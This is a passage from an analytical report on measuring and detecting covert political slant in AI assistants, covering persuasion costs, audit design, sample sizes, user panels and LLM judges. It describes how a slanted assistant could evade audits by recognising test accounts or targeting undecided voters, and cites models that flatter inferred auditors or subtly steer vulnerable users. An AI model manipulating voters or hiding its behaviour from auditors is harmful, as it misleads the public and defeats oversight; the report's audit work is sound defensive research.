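The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of how Chen and colleagues adjusted the effects. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would remain in real life and used the lowest answer, 1%, but they assumed that the chatbot's effect would remain in full. Using the experts' median answer, 14%, would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect remained too, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect, and their figures don't show which method is cheaper.

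Their evidence that chatbots are hard to scale is more convincing. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a reward, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, advertising to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

A company that already runs a popular assistant does not face this problem, because the 8% of adults who sought election information from chatbots, about 21 million people, did so without any campaign paying to recruit them. Chen and colleagues spent about $0.05 on computing for each conversation, which a provider would spend anyway. Even if the provider counted all of it as a cost of persuasion, each persuaded voter would cost $1 if the lasting effect were 5 points, and about $6 if it were 0.8 points, as in the cautious case.

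The main risks for a provider would include an employee or auditor exposing the slant. The provider also can't make users ask about politics. An assistant that kept bringing up the election unprompted would reach more people, but it would also attract attention.

### Repetition, fading and competing messages

The estimates so far assume one conversation per person. People who return to the same assistant might be influenced more, and Epstein's group tested the effect of repeated searches in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*. In May 2016, undecided American voters searched for information about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Some searched three times, always with results slanted towards the same candidate. The second search offered 20 new results and 10 from the first, and the third offered 10 new results and 20 from the earlier two.

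VMP was 14.3% after the first search, 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. If the groups started evenly split, these figures correspond to total gains of about 7, 10 and 11 percentage points for the favoured candidate. Each search after the first added about 40% as much as the one before, whereas three equal effects would have given a VMP of 43%. If this ratio held for further searches, VMP would level off at about 24%, or 1.7 times the effect of the first search.

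The same thing happened on imitations of X and Alexa:

| Platform | VMP after one exposure | After two | After three | Third relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 1.6 times |
| X | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% | 1.4 times |
| Alexa | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 1.4 times |

These figures are imprecise. Only 176 people made three slanted searches, and if they began evenly split, a VMP of 14.3% means the favoured candidate gained about 13 supporters. The researchers did not preregister their methods, and participants answered the same voting questions after every search, which may have encouraged some to go along with what they read. The search data came from just two days, so the experiment cannot show how repetition works over a campaign.

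Over a longer period, repetition may matter mostly because it renews an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose that every conversation moves a user by e points and a share r of the accumulated shift remains when the next one takes place. After many conversations, the total approaches

e / (1 − r)

With one political conversation a month and r = 0.4, the total is about 1.7e. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it would be nearly 5e. But this calculation assumes that every conversation has its full effect, and the repeated searches suggest that later ones add much less. For people who regularly discuss politics with a slanted assistant, a total of 1 to 1.7 times the effect of one conversation seems a reasonable guess. Using this range instead of the 40% persistence in the cautious case would raise the estimate from 0.03 points to between 0.08 and 0.14.

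The effect may also fade more slowly than 40% implies. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 57% of the movement on the scale remained after five weeks, but only about 38% of the gain in the share of participants who supported the tuition policy remained. These measures are not quite the same, because the scale averages three policies, but the difference is another reason to treat opinions and votes separately.

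Voters in a major campaign also hear a great deal from both sides. *A New Survey Tackles the Question* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey of 1,545 voters by a Republican-aligned group after the midterms. Democrats had reminded 44% of them to vote early, and Republicans had reminded 36%. Across 12 kinds of contact, more people heard mainly from Democrats than mainly from Republicans, but usually by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

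A forecaster should not subtract these competing messages again, because Lin and colleagues measured persistence while real campaigns were under way.

### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so the greatest uncertainty comes from the input with the widest plausible range, the effect per exposed user. The central forecasts for that effect run from 1 point for a mild slant about well-known candidates to 11 points for a strong slant on an unfamiliar matter. The survey figures for election use vary less, by a factor of five (from 8% to 40%), and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions asked.

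This input depends heavily on the kind of contest. If use of assistants for election information rose from 8% to 40%, the cautious national estimate would still be only 0.16 points. An operator could get a larger shift at today's level of use by choosing a contest that few voters know anything about, provided enough of them ask an assistant about it.

Use of AI assistants is the input most likely to change quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. A forecast for the 2028 presidential election should therefore not rely on usage figures from a midterm.

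The most important unknown for an operator who wants to stay hidden is how much a mild slant persuades. The forecast for well-known candidates is 0 to 2 points per user. If the most widely used assistant had such a slant and its users kept returning to it, the average shift at current levels of use would be 0 to about 0.25 points (0.08 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.7 for the upper end).

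## Testing an assistant for slant with matched questions

In the cautious national case, a slanted assistant would shift the vote by about 0.05 percentage points, too little to detect in an election result. The slant itself should be much easier to detect, because anyone can question an assistant and examine its answers.

An audit for slant works best with matched questions, which are identical except for the side, party or person they concern. An auditor might ask "What are the main criticisms of Reed's housing plan?" in one conversation and ask the same question about Cole's plan in another. A mild answer about Reed proves little, since the plan may have few critics. But if the assistant is mild about Reed and harsh about Cole across hundreds of subjects, that is good evidence of slant.

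### What audits of search engines found

Researchers had to define bias in search results long before assistants existed. Damião and colleagues trace one early method to Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, who compared each search engine with the average of several. Their method can identify an unusual engine but misses any slant that all the engines share. Later audits, mostly American, averaged the political leanings of the sites on the results page. Some found that mainstream left-leaning outlets dominated, while others found that hyperpartisan and far-right sources had become more visible. Even a clear result is hard to interpret. Raters class many widely trusted American outlets as left-leaning, so an engine that simply favoured trusted outlets would look biased.

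*Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) examined Google's search suggestions for the names of 55 German politicians. The researchers entered each name, added each letter of the alphabet, and then used the suggestions as new queries, up to eight levels deep. In two days they collected 21,407 suggestions, which they sorted into politics, places and personal life. No characteristic, such as a politician's gender, office or party, explained more than about 11% of the variation in these topics. With so many comparisons, some differences of that size would appear by chance. The researchers dropped one former minister, Gerd Müller, because most of the suggestions were about a footballer with the same name.

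Damião and colleagues found that search results over-represented Europe's radical right. They used automated browsers with no browsing history to enter the same queries into four search engines at the same time. In Google's results, the radical right's share of political mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its previous election result and 17 points above its share of media coverage. Before the US presidential election, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, and the figure was 62% when the economy was excluded. The other engines were more balanced. The researchers counted mentions without judging their tone, so an article about a party's scandal counted the same as the party's own website.

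### Choosing questions that people really ask

Many audits of assistants use political quizzes, which are quick to run and score. Timoneda cites a study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. In another study Timoneda cites, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Voters rarely ask an assistant to fill in a quiz, and the positions Aldahoul and colleagues measured for 43 models barely showed in conversations.

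A quiz may also mislead the model about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that, under the usual audit prompts, all six models tested answered more like Democrats than Republicans. When the prompt explicitly identified the user as conservative, this lean collapsed and in several cases reversed. Identifying the user as progressive changed almost nothing. The models may therefore have answered the usual prompts as if a progressive had written them.

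Real conversations, like the ones Aldahoul and colleagues reused, are a better source of questions, but public posts are easier to obtain. According to Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election*, the Yomiuri Shimbun counted 4,700 posts on X in January 2026 that mentioned the election and addressed Grok. People probably ask different things in private, so an auditor should check the mix of questions against surveys. In Pew's survey, for example, far more people wanted to know candidates' positions than wanted help choosing.

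Common questions should also count for more in the final score. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gave equal weight to all 1,350 matched pairs on 150 topics. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about.

### Writing the pairs

An auditor can swap either the subject of a question or the side the user wants argued. Phan and colleagues swap subjects, pairing Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism, and ask the model to argue for and against each. Anthropic pairs requests for the same task from opposing perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's approach to healthcare.

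Pairs of questions that look symmetrical may not be. Obama and Reagan governed in different decades and made different decisions, so two fair critiques of them would still differ. If Cole has a fraud conviction and Reed does not, an honest assistant will be harsher about Cole. To avoid this problem, an auditor can invent two candidates with the same record and different parties, so that any difference in the answers comes from the party label. But an operator could slant every answer about Reed without affecting answers about invented people, so an audit needs pairs of real candidates as well as invented ones.

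Matched questions also need equally strong wording. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The strongly liberal versions reduced the models' objectivity more than the strongly conservative ones did. The models may be slanted, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative. An auditor can check by asking people from both parties to rate how loaded each question is before testing any assistant with it.

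### Asking through the product that the public uses

Most audits send questions through a programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. This is cheap and fast, but the answers may differ from those in the app, where the company adds its own instructions and filters. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, chose the API even though they expected chatbots to behave differently. Most chatbots limited the number of messages and adapted to past chats, so the team would have needed new accounts every day.

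The set-up of a test can affect how fairly it compares companies' models. In its comparison, Anthropic tested its own models with the instructions they have in the Claude app, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any. Anthropic says that such instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is.

The difference matters even more for covert slant, because an operator could slant the app without changing the programming interface. A reasonable compromise is to ask most of the questions through the interface and repeat a random few hundred in the app, in fresh conversations. If the two sets of answers differ, only the app's answers reflect what voters see.

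The auditor should also record the date, language, country and model version, and spread the questions over several days, because an audit done in one afternoon mostly tests the sources the assistant uses that afternoon. Zhang and Xiao found that on any given policy issue in Japan's election, at most 9% of the pages that AI systems cited over a week were cited every day.

The test needs complete answers. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut answers off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Many answers from models with web search ended before they reached their main point, which made them look more alike than they were.

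### Scoring the answers

An assistant can favour a side without ever endorsing it, so an auditor has to score several features of each answer:

| Feature | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Which side the answer supports, and how strongly | Treating a refusal as a moderate opinion |
| Refusals | How often each side's questions go unanswered | Leaving them out of the results |
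| Caveats | Objections and warnings added to each side's case | Rewarding caveats that fill space |
| Tone | Whether similar conduct gets similar words | Relying on a judge with its own slant |
| Omissions | Which facts from a list prepared in advance are missing | Writing the list after reading the answers |
| Sources | Who published the pages cited | Counting a party's newspaper as independent press |

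Refusals are the hardest answers to interpret. Timoneda points out that an assistant could average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 by refusing every question, by always giving a balanced view, or by telling liberals and conservatives what they want to hear. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7% of its answers about abortion, while the other five systems declined in 76% to 100%. Scoring those refusals as 5 would have made nearly all the systems look moderate. Refusal rates can also be uneven. Timoneda cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English.

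Most auditors use another language model as the judge because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. In Anthropic's test, two model judges from different companies agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But two judges can agree because they share a slant. Timoneda's two judges agreed on 93.9% of classifications and their stance scores correlated at 0.92, but the correlation with a human coder was only 0.74.

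Judges can also apply the same rule differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that its judges disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Some precautions are easy to take. The auditor can replace the names Reed and Cole with letters before the judge scores the answers, use judges from several companies, and have people from both parties score a sample. It also helps to mix in answers from an assistant told to favour one side and check whether the judge detects the slant. Phan and colleagues report that ordinary models' answers were often indistinguishable from those of a model told to manipulate users while appearing neutral. They take this as evidence that ordinary models are slanted, but it could also mean that the scoring can't distinguish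 deliberate slant from ordinary unevenness.

### Deciding what counts as neutral

With matched questions, equal treatment of the two sides is the natural standard for neutrality. Questions such as "Who should I vote for?" have no matching partner, so the auditor needs an outside standard, and which one they choose can determine whether the assistant appears slanted. Damião and colleagues found that ChatGPT mentioned Europe's radical right more than polls or past results would predict, but not more than media coverage would. On US issues, it mentioned topics that mostly interest Republicans almost twice as often as topics that mostly interest Democrats, but its choice of issues roughly matched what voters as a whole considered important.

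Another standard is how well the advice fits each voter's own views. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared Gemini's advice to German voters with that of a model based on experts' ratings of the parties. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the expert model, and the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Despite this tilt, following Gemini's advice would have matched just over half of the voters with a party closer to their views, and about 12% with one further away.

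An auditor who picks the standard after seeing the answers can reach almost any verdict. Timoneda avoided this by registering the questions, the scoring method and a target range for each topic before collecting data. If auditors publish everything, developers can train their models to pass, so auditors can keep some of the questions secret until the audit is over.

### Changes during an election season

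Cen and colleagues ran the largest audit of this kind. From July to November 2024, they asked 12 models 573 questions, each in 22 versions, nearly every day. Some versions added a detail such as "I am a Democrat", and others added an instruction such as "Explain your reasoning".

The set included questions whose answers should not change during a campaign, such as what a candidate's voting record was before 2024. If a model with no internet access starts giving different answers to these questions, the model itself has probably changed. The team found sudden, lasting shifts around 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift affected GPT-4o and coincided with a new version of that model. The other two have no known explanation.

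Several Claude and GPT models changed on the same day, 3 September, which is odd because rival companies make them. The team's own system began using a different Perplexity model that day, so something in the set-up may have caused the shift. The changes were also slight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, began to apologise before declining to predict vote shares. The researchers measured how much the wording of answers changed, not which side it favoured, so these shifts are not evidence of slant, though they do show that an audit can go out of date overnight.

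When the team asked which candidate best fitted various descriptions, the models most often linked Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and often linked Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Again, whether this is slant depends on the standard, since the models may be repeating how the press described the candidates.

### Voting advice in Japan

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models with web search on Japan's February 2026 general election. They sent the models 36,300 invented voter profiles. Each profile gave a gender, region and type of area, and most also gave an opinion on one of 12 issues. The model then had to pick one of 11 parties.

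Opinions shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, and demographic details by 7 at most. The models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to profiles with a left-wing opinion. Opposition to amending the constitution, for example, raised the party's share of recommendations by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model. Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on that issue. When the profile included no opinion, no model recommended the Communists more than about 7% of the time. A follow-up in March with four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the same pattern.

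Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the web pages available to the models. The Communist Party's website is open to AI systems and includes a newspaper that looks like independent journalism, while major Japanese newspapers block AI systems. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether removing the party's pages changed the recommendations. The prompt also listed the parties in a fixed order, with the Communists ahead of both Reiwa and the Social Democrats. Shuffling the list would have tested whether the models pick the first party that fits.

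Refusals were also uneven. GPT-5 Mini declined to recommend a party to 21% of profiles with right-wing opinions and 16% of those with left-wing ones. It declined for 38% of profiles with right-wing opinions on foreign workers.

No company seems to have intended this, and auditors who only asked the models for their own opinions would have missed it.

### Developers' own tests

Developers' tests of their own models give much more reassuring results than outside audits do. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, the share of pairs treated even-handedly was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These models are now a year old. Anthropic still tests for political bias, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has sections on even-handedness and election integrity.

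Phan and colleagues scored newer models from 25% (Grok 4.3) to 47% (Grok 4.1 Fast) for consistent framing, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41% and GPT-5.5 at 38%. These scores differ from Anthropic's largely because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic's test measures whether both sides got similarly deep and helpful answers. Phan and colleagues' judge checks for 38 techniques, such as adding warnings to only one side's case, and grades each pair of answers as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. If those grades are evenly spaced, a model with a slight bias in every pair would score 50%.

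Phan and colleagues also score helpfulness separately, because a model can score well on either measure alone while answering badly. It can look consistent by hedging every answer, which helps nobody, or look helpful by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user asks for, though each answer may be manipulative. The newer models scored between 64% and 88% for helpfulness, closer to Anthropic's figures.

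Neither percentage shows which side a model favours. A model that gave worse answers to Republicans half the time and to Democrats the other half would be unreliable, but it would not shift an election toward either party. An audit for political influence needs to report the direction of each difference as well as its size.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to judge ChatGPT's answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and stating political opinions as its own. On OpenAI's test questions, GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, computer code and other nonpolitical requests, so if 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased. The test left out web search, although many election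 questions depend on it.

A company that writes the questions, sets the standard and supplies the judge can easily favor its own models. Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing its questions and its instructions to the judge, and its own models did not come first. But a developer's test is poor protection against deliberate slant, because an operator who wanted to hide its slant would be unlikely to publish a test that revealed it.

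### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor asks neutral questions about the race between Reed and Cole and records which candidate each answer favours. A balanced assistant should favour each about half the time. A tilt is the distance from that even split, so if 55% of answers favour Reed, the tilt is 5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a tilt at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

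n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / tilt²

independent answers, with the tilt written as a fraction. The same formula works for matched questions if the auditor records which side did better in each pair, but every result then takes two answers. Comparing two dates takes twice as many at each date, because both measurements contain random error.

| Tilt, or change in tilt | Answers at one date | Answers at each of two dates |
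|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 392 |
| 5 points | 785 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 39,200 |

By this measure, Damião and colleagues' 128 answers from assistants in Europe were enough to reliably detect a tilt between two sides of at least about 12 points. With their 77 American answers, the tilt would have to be at least about 16 points.

A large enough audit can detect a slant too mild to see in any single answer. If an operator gives Reed an edge so slight that the judge can identify the favoured side in only 55% of pairs, 785 pairs will usually reveal it. But if the judge is itself biased and picks Reed in 52% of perfectly balanced pairs, a fair assistant will look slanted, and adding more pairs will make the auditor more confident in that wrong conclusion.

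Scoring many features raises the risk of false alarms. With six independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, a perfectly balanced assistant would fail at least one about 26% of the time. The auditor should name one main measure in advance.

The formula assumes independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If the auditor asks each question m times and the answers have a correlation of ρ, the total number needed grows by a factor of

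1 + (m − 1)ρ

The table shows the effect for a 5-point tilt and a correlation of 0.5:

| Times each question is asked | Factor | Total answers | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 785 | 785 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1,180 | 590 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,360 | 470 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 8,240 | 410 |

Asking every question 20 times takes more than ten times as many answers as asking each once, and still requires over 400 different questions. More repetition could not reduce that number below about 390 (785 × 0.5). Repeated answers show how the assistant handles those questions, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle the thousands of others that voters might ask.

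Cen and colleagues set their models to give the least random answers possible, and found that answers from different days were highly correlated and sometimes identical. If an auditor asked 573 questions on each of 100 days and the correlation was 0.9, the 57,300 answers would provide only as much information as about 640 independent ones, which is not quite enough to detect a 5-point tilt. Answers to questions on the same topic can be correlated too, so 1,350 pairs on 150 topics may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent pairs.

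Asking the same questions on both dates makes change easier to detect, because the peculiarities of each question largely cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 and a shift that affects all questions about equally, the number of answers needed at each date to detect a 5-point change falls from 1,570 to about 785. A good audit therefore keeps a fixed set of questions to track changes and draws new ones each time to measure the overall tilt.

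### Why a survey of voters needs far more people

An audit can show that an assistant is slanted, but not that the slant has changed anyone's vote. To measure the effect on votes directly, researchers would have to compare voters who used a slanted assistant with voters who used a balanced one. Detecting a difference of 0.5 percentage points in an evenly split vote would take about 157,000 people in each group. The shift in the cautious national case is a tenth of that size, so detecting it would take a hundred times as many people, nearly 16 million per group.

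Testing an assistant with matched questions also costs far less than surveying people. Cen and colleagues' requests to OpenAI's models cost about 0.7 cents each, so the 9,800 short answers in 4,900 matched pairs would cost around $70, plus the cost of scoring them. Chen and colleagues could hold a conversation with a paid survey participant for $2.39. Surveying 314,000 people at that price would cost about $750,000.

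## Detecting slant that only some users see

An auditor who asks matched questions from a new account learns only what the assistant tells new accounts. An operator could keep those answers balanced and favour Reed only when a user seems undecided, lives in a close district or asks during the last week of the campaign. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes this kind of covert influence, which may appear only with certain phrasings, for certain users or in occasional answers. The paper cites research in which a model answered most people properly but subtly steered those who seemed vulnerable.

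Search engines can also treat users differently, but a results page consists mostly of links to public pages, which researchers can archive and compare. An assistant writes each answer in a private conversation. The answer may depend on everything the user said earlier, and the same question can produce a different one a minute later. A voter who gets an odd answer can't easily find out whether others got it too.

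Retesting may also be impossible. Zhang and Xiao wanted to test the Grok models from an earlier study of Japan's February 2026 election, but the models were no longer available, so they used Gemini instead.

Assistants are easier to audit than search engines in one way, because many save a user's past conversations, whereas a page of search results usually disappears when the user closes it. Volunteers can donate their old conversations to auditors, but auditors outside the company cannot see the rest.

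### What each method can catch

| Method | Slant it can catch | Slant it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Slant triggered by traits the auditor gives the accounts | Slant triggered by other traits, or switched off for accounts that look like tests |
| User panels | Slant in what real people receive, including kinds nobody thought to test for | Slant aimed at small groups or at people who don't join panels |
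| Regular repetition | Sudden changes | Slant that was there from the start, or that comes and goes between tests |
| Disclosure of instructions and model versions | Written orders to favour a side | Slant from training, or from instructions the company leaves out |
| Access to company records | Rules for treating users differently | Anything the company didn't record or doesn't hand over |
| Experiments run by the provider with an independent body | Slant caused by a component that the provider can switch off | Slant the provider removes before the experiment |

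### Simulated users and repeated tests

Auditors use simulated users, which are automated accounts with chosen profiles, to see what a system shows to people with those profiles. Zhang and Xiao used a simpler version, adding a description of a voter to each question about the 2024 US presidential race. They measured the Democratic Party's share of the words that each answer devoted to the two parties. With GPT-4o mini, the share was 61.1% when the voter was a Democrat and 49.5% when the voter was a Republican, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points with GPT-5 mini and 3.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

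An audit can detect this slant only if its user profiles contain the information the model responds to. When Zhang and Xiao only hinted at a voter's politics, with details such as religiosity and interest in politics, GPT-4o mini gave the Democrats 56.9% of the words for both left-leaning and right-leaning profiles. An auditor who used only those hints would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't adapt to a user's politics.

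A gap between Democrats and Republicans does not prove manipulation either, because it may come from sycophancy, and a party's share of the words does not show whether they are favourable. But sycophancy pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, while an operator who favours Reed would push both groups in the same direction or target undecided voters. The simulated users should therefore include undecided people as well as supporters of each side.

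Testing many profiles is cheap. Combining 50 states, three political leanings and four age groups gives 600 profiles. Detecting a 5-point tilt takes 785 answers per profile, or 471,000 in total, which would cost about $3,300 at the price Cen and colleagues paid for short answers. At the usual 5% significance level, about 30 of the 600 profiles would look slanted by chance. The auditor can retest those with new questions, and only one or two should look slanted again by chance.

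Making the accounts realistic is harder. Questions sent through a programming interface don't carry the history that a real account builds up over months. An operator could also recognise test accounts by their regular timing or lack of ordinary conversations, and give them balanced answers.

Repeating an audit regularly helps detect slant that appears only on certain days. An auditor who asks 785 questions on one random day each week has only a two-in-seven chance of testing during a slant that lasts two days. Asking 112 questions every day covers the whole week with about the same number of questions, but a single day's answers would reliably reveal only a tilt of about 13 points or more. A reasonable compromise is to ask a small set every day and run a larger test whenever the answers change suddenly.

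### Panels of real users

A user panel is a group of real people who agree to share what a system shows them. Gauthier and colleagues used the survey company YouGov to recruit one for their experiment on X. They paid participants extra to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each type of feed. Only 784 people ran it at the start, about 13% of those who completed the first survey, and 599 ran it at the end. The extension worked only in Chrome on desktop computers, so it couldn't record what people saw on their phones.

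A panel for AI assistants would face the same problems, and people may be even less willing to share their conversations because these can include medical or financial questions. Software on the user's device could pick out the political conversations and delete names before sending them. But people might still withhold the conversations that matter most, such as those in which they were unsure how to vote.

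The best-known political monitoring panel belongs to Epstein's group. Epstein argues that researchers have to look "over the shoulders of real people" because technology companies personalise what they show. He compares the method to Nielsen's measurement of television audiences. The project started small in 2016, and in 2022 it recorded 2.5 million items, such as search results and video recommendations, from the computers of 2,742 voters in ten swing states. By May 2024, the panel included more than 14,500 registered voters across all 50 states and had collected over 90 million items.

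Epstein told a Texas Senate committee that month that Google was sending voter registration reminders to Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans. He also said that Google's search results in Texas had a liberal bias for liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, and that YouTube recommended videos with a liberal bias to Texan voters at twice the rate expected by chance.

The first objection is that balancing a panel by party doesn't make it representative, because people who let researchers record their screens may differ from other voters in age, browser or interest in politics. Those differences could affect what Google shows them. The gap in reminders could also have an innocent cause if, for example, the Democrats on the panel visited the page with the reminders more often. And the panel members were already registered to vote, so the reminders could not have added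 any of them to the electoral roll.

Scoring is a second problem. As in earlier audits of search engines, results could look liberal simply because raters class many trusted news outlets as left-leaning. "Twice the rate expected by chance" also depends on the expected mix of videos, and YouTube may not have equal numbers of liberal and conservative videos on every subject. If liberals, moderates and conservatives all saw the same bias, a test from a new account would probably have detected it too.

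The weakest step is inferring that slanted results changed votes. A panel can record what people saw, but it has no comparable group of voters who saw balanced results. Epstein's estimates of millions of shifted votes therefore still depend on the laboratory experiments.

Epstein also claims that monitoring reduces bias. After three senators sent Google a letter about the findings in November 2020, the company reportedly stopped its partisan voting reminders and removed the bias from its search results that day. Epstein says the results also became steadily less biased in the six months after the national panel went public in November 2023. Monitoring may deter companies, but changes in the news or in Google's systems could also explain these results. The presidential election also took place in November 2020, so Google had less reason to keep reminding people to vote.

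Even a panel this large can miss narrow targeting. If an operator slants answers for one voter in 1,000, a panel of 14,500 would include about 15 of the targeted voters. If 8% of them used a chatbot for election information, as in Pew's survey before the 2026 midterms, only about one panelist might have seen the slant.

### Why judging answers one by one fails

Once a panel has collected answers, the auditor could use a language model to judge whether each one is slanted. But if slant is rare, most of the answers the model flags will be false positives, even if the model is accurate.

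Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is slanted, and a detector flags 95% of slanted answers and 5% of balanced ones. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 slanted ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 balanced ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged answers, or about 2%, would be slanted.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = c × s / (c × s + w × (1 − s))

where s is the share of answers that are slanted, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and w is the share of balanced answers it wrongly flags. Catching every slanted answer would barely help, because the false alarms come from the much larger number of balanced ones. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 balanced answer in 1,000.

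Srivastav and colleagues found that real judges make far more mistakes than this. They defined ten kinds of hidden intention (a covert aim in a model's answers that can manipulate users), including political manipulation, promoting products, and inventing a consensus. They set up two small open models to answer 4,000 prompts, with a hidden intention in half of the answers. They made the manipulation obvious and limited each conversation to one reply, so slant in a real assistant should be harder to detect.

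Some judges knew which kind of manipulation to look for, while others knew only that there might be some. The table shows average error rates across the ten kinds. The last column applies the formula to the judges that didn't know the kind, assuming that 1 answer in 1,000 is manipulative.

| Judge | Knew the kind: wrongly flagged, missed | Didn't know the kind: wrongly flagged, missed | Alarms that would be right |
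|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10%, 12% | 19%, 20% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 10%, 22% | 3%, 52% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15%, 7% | 66%, 2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11%, 18% | 10%, 27% | 0.7% |

Newer models may do better, but the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 mostly brought fewer false alarms at the expense of more missed cases. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped only partly. Simpler classifiers often failed when the same kind of manipulation appeared in a new context. The researchers also read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen's QwQ-32B, and found that this reasoning often led it to treat manipulative answers as harmless.

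These results don't show how common slant is in real assistants. Srivastav and colleagues found at least one example of the relevant manipulation in every deployed model they checked, but they used prompts likely to produce it and did not try to measure its frequency.

### Comparing groups of answers

An auditor can find out whether one group of users gets more slanted answers than another without being able to tell reliably which answers are slanted. In the example above, suppose all the slanted answers go to undecided voters in one district who ask about the race. This group receives 0.5% of all answers, and a fifth of its answers are slanted. The detector would flag 23% of the group's answers, compared with 5% of everyone else's. With about 55 independent answers from the group and 55 from other users, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

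This works because the detector's false alarms occur in both groups and largely cancel out. It also avoids the need to define a perfectly neutral answer, which Srivastav and colleagues consider an open problem. They suggest audits of whole populations as one of several defences.

But the auditor has to compare the right groups. If the same slanted answers were spread across all users, the detector would flag 5.09% of answers instead of 5%. Detecting that difference would take more than 900,000 answers from the suspect assistant and as many from a balanced one. Searching through many groups also makes false alarms more likely, so the auditor can search half of the data for a suspicious group, then test that group on the other half.

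The detector's errors must also be similar in both groups. If undecided voters ask vaguer questions, the detector may flag more of the answers they get, even when none are slanted. To avoid this, the auditor can put a panel member's question to the assistant again from a new account on the same day. A judge who doesn't know which account got which answer then decides which is more favourable to Reed. If no slant is aimed at panel members, the judge should pick their answers about half the time.

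### Company records and the Digital Services Act

Providers have the most complete evidence, including conversation records, past instructions and the results of their own tests. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to request some of it from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that the Digital Services Act's strictest rules would apply to ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections, among other duties. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web when responding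 to users.

It is uncertain how far this covers answers written without a web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the 159.1 million users counted for search are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers might get records about cited sources but not about slant from the model itself.

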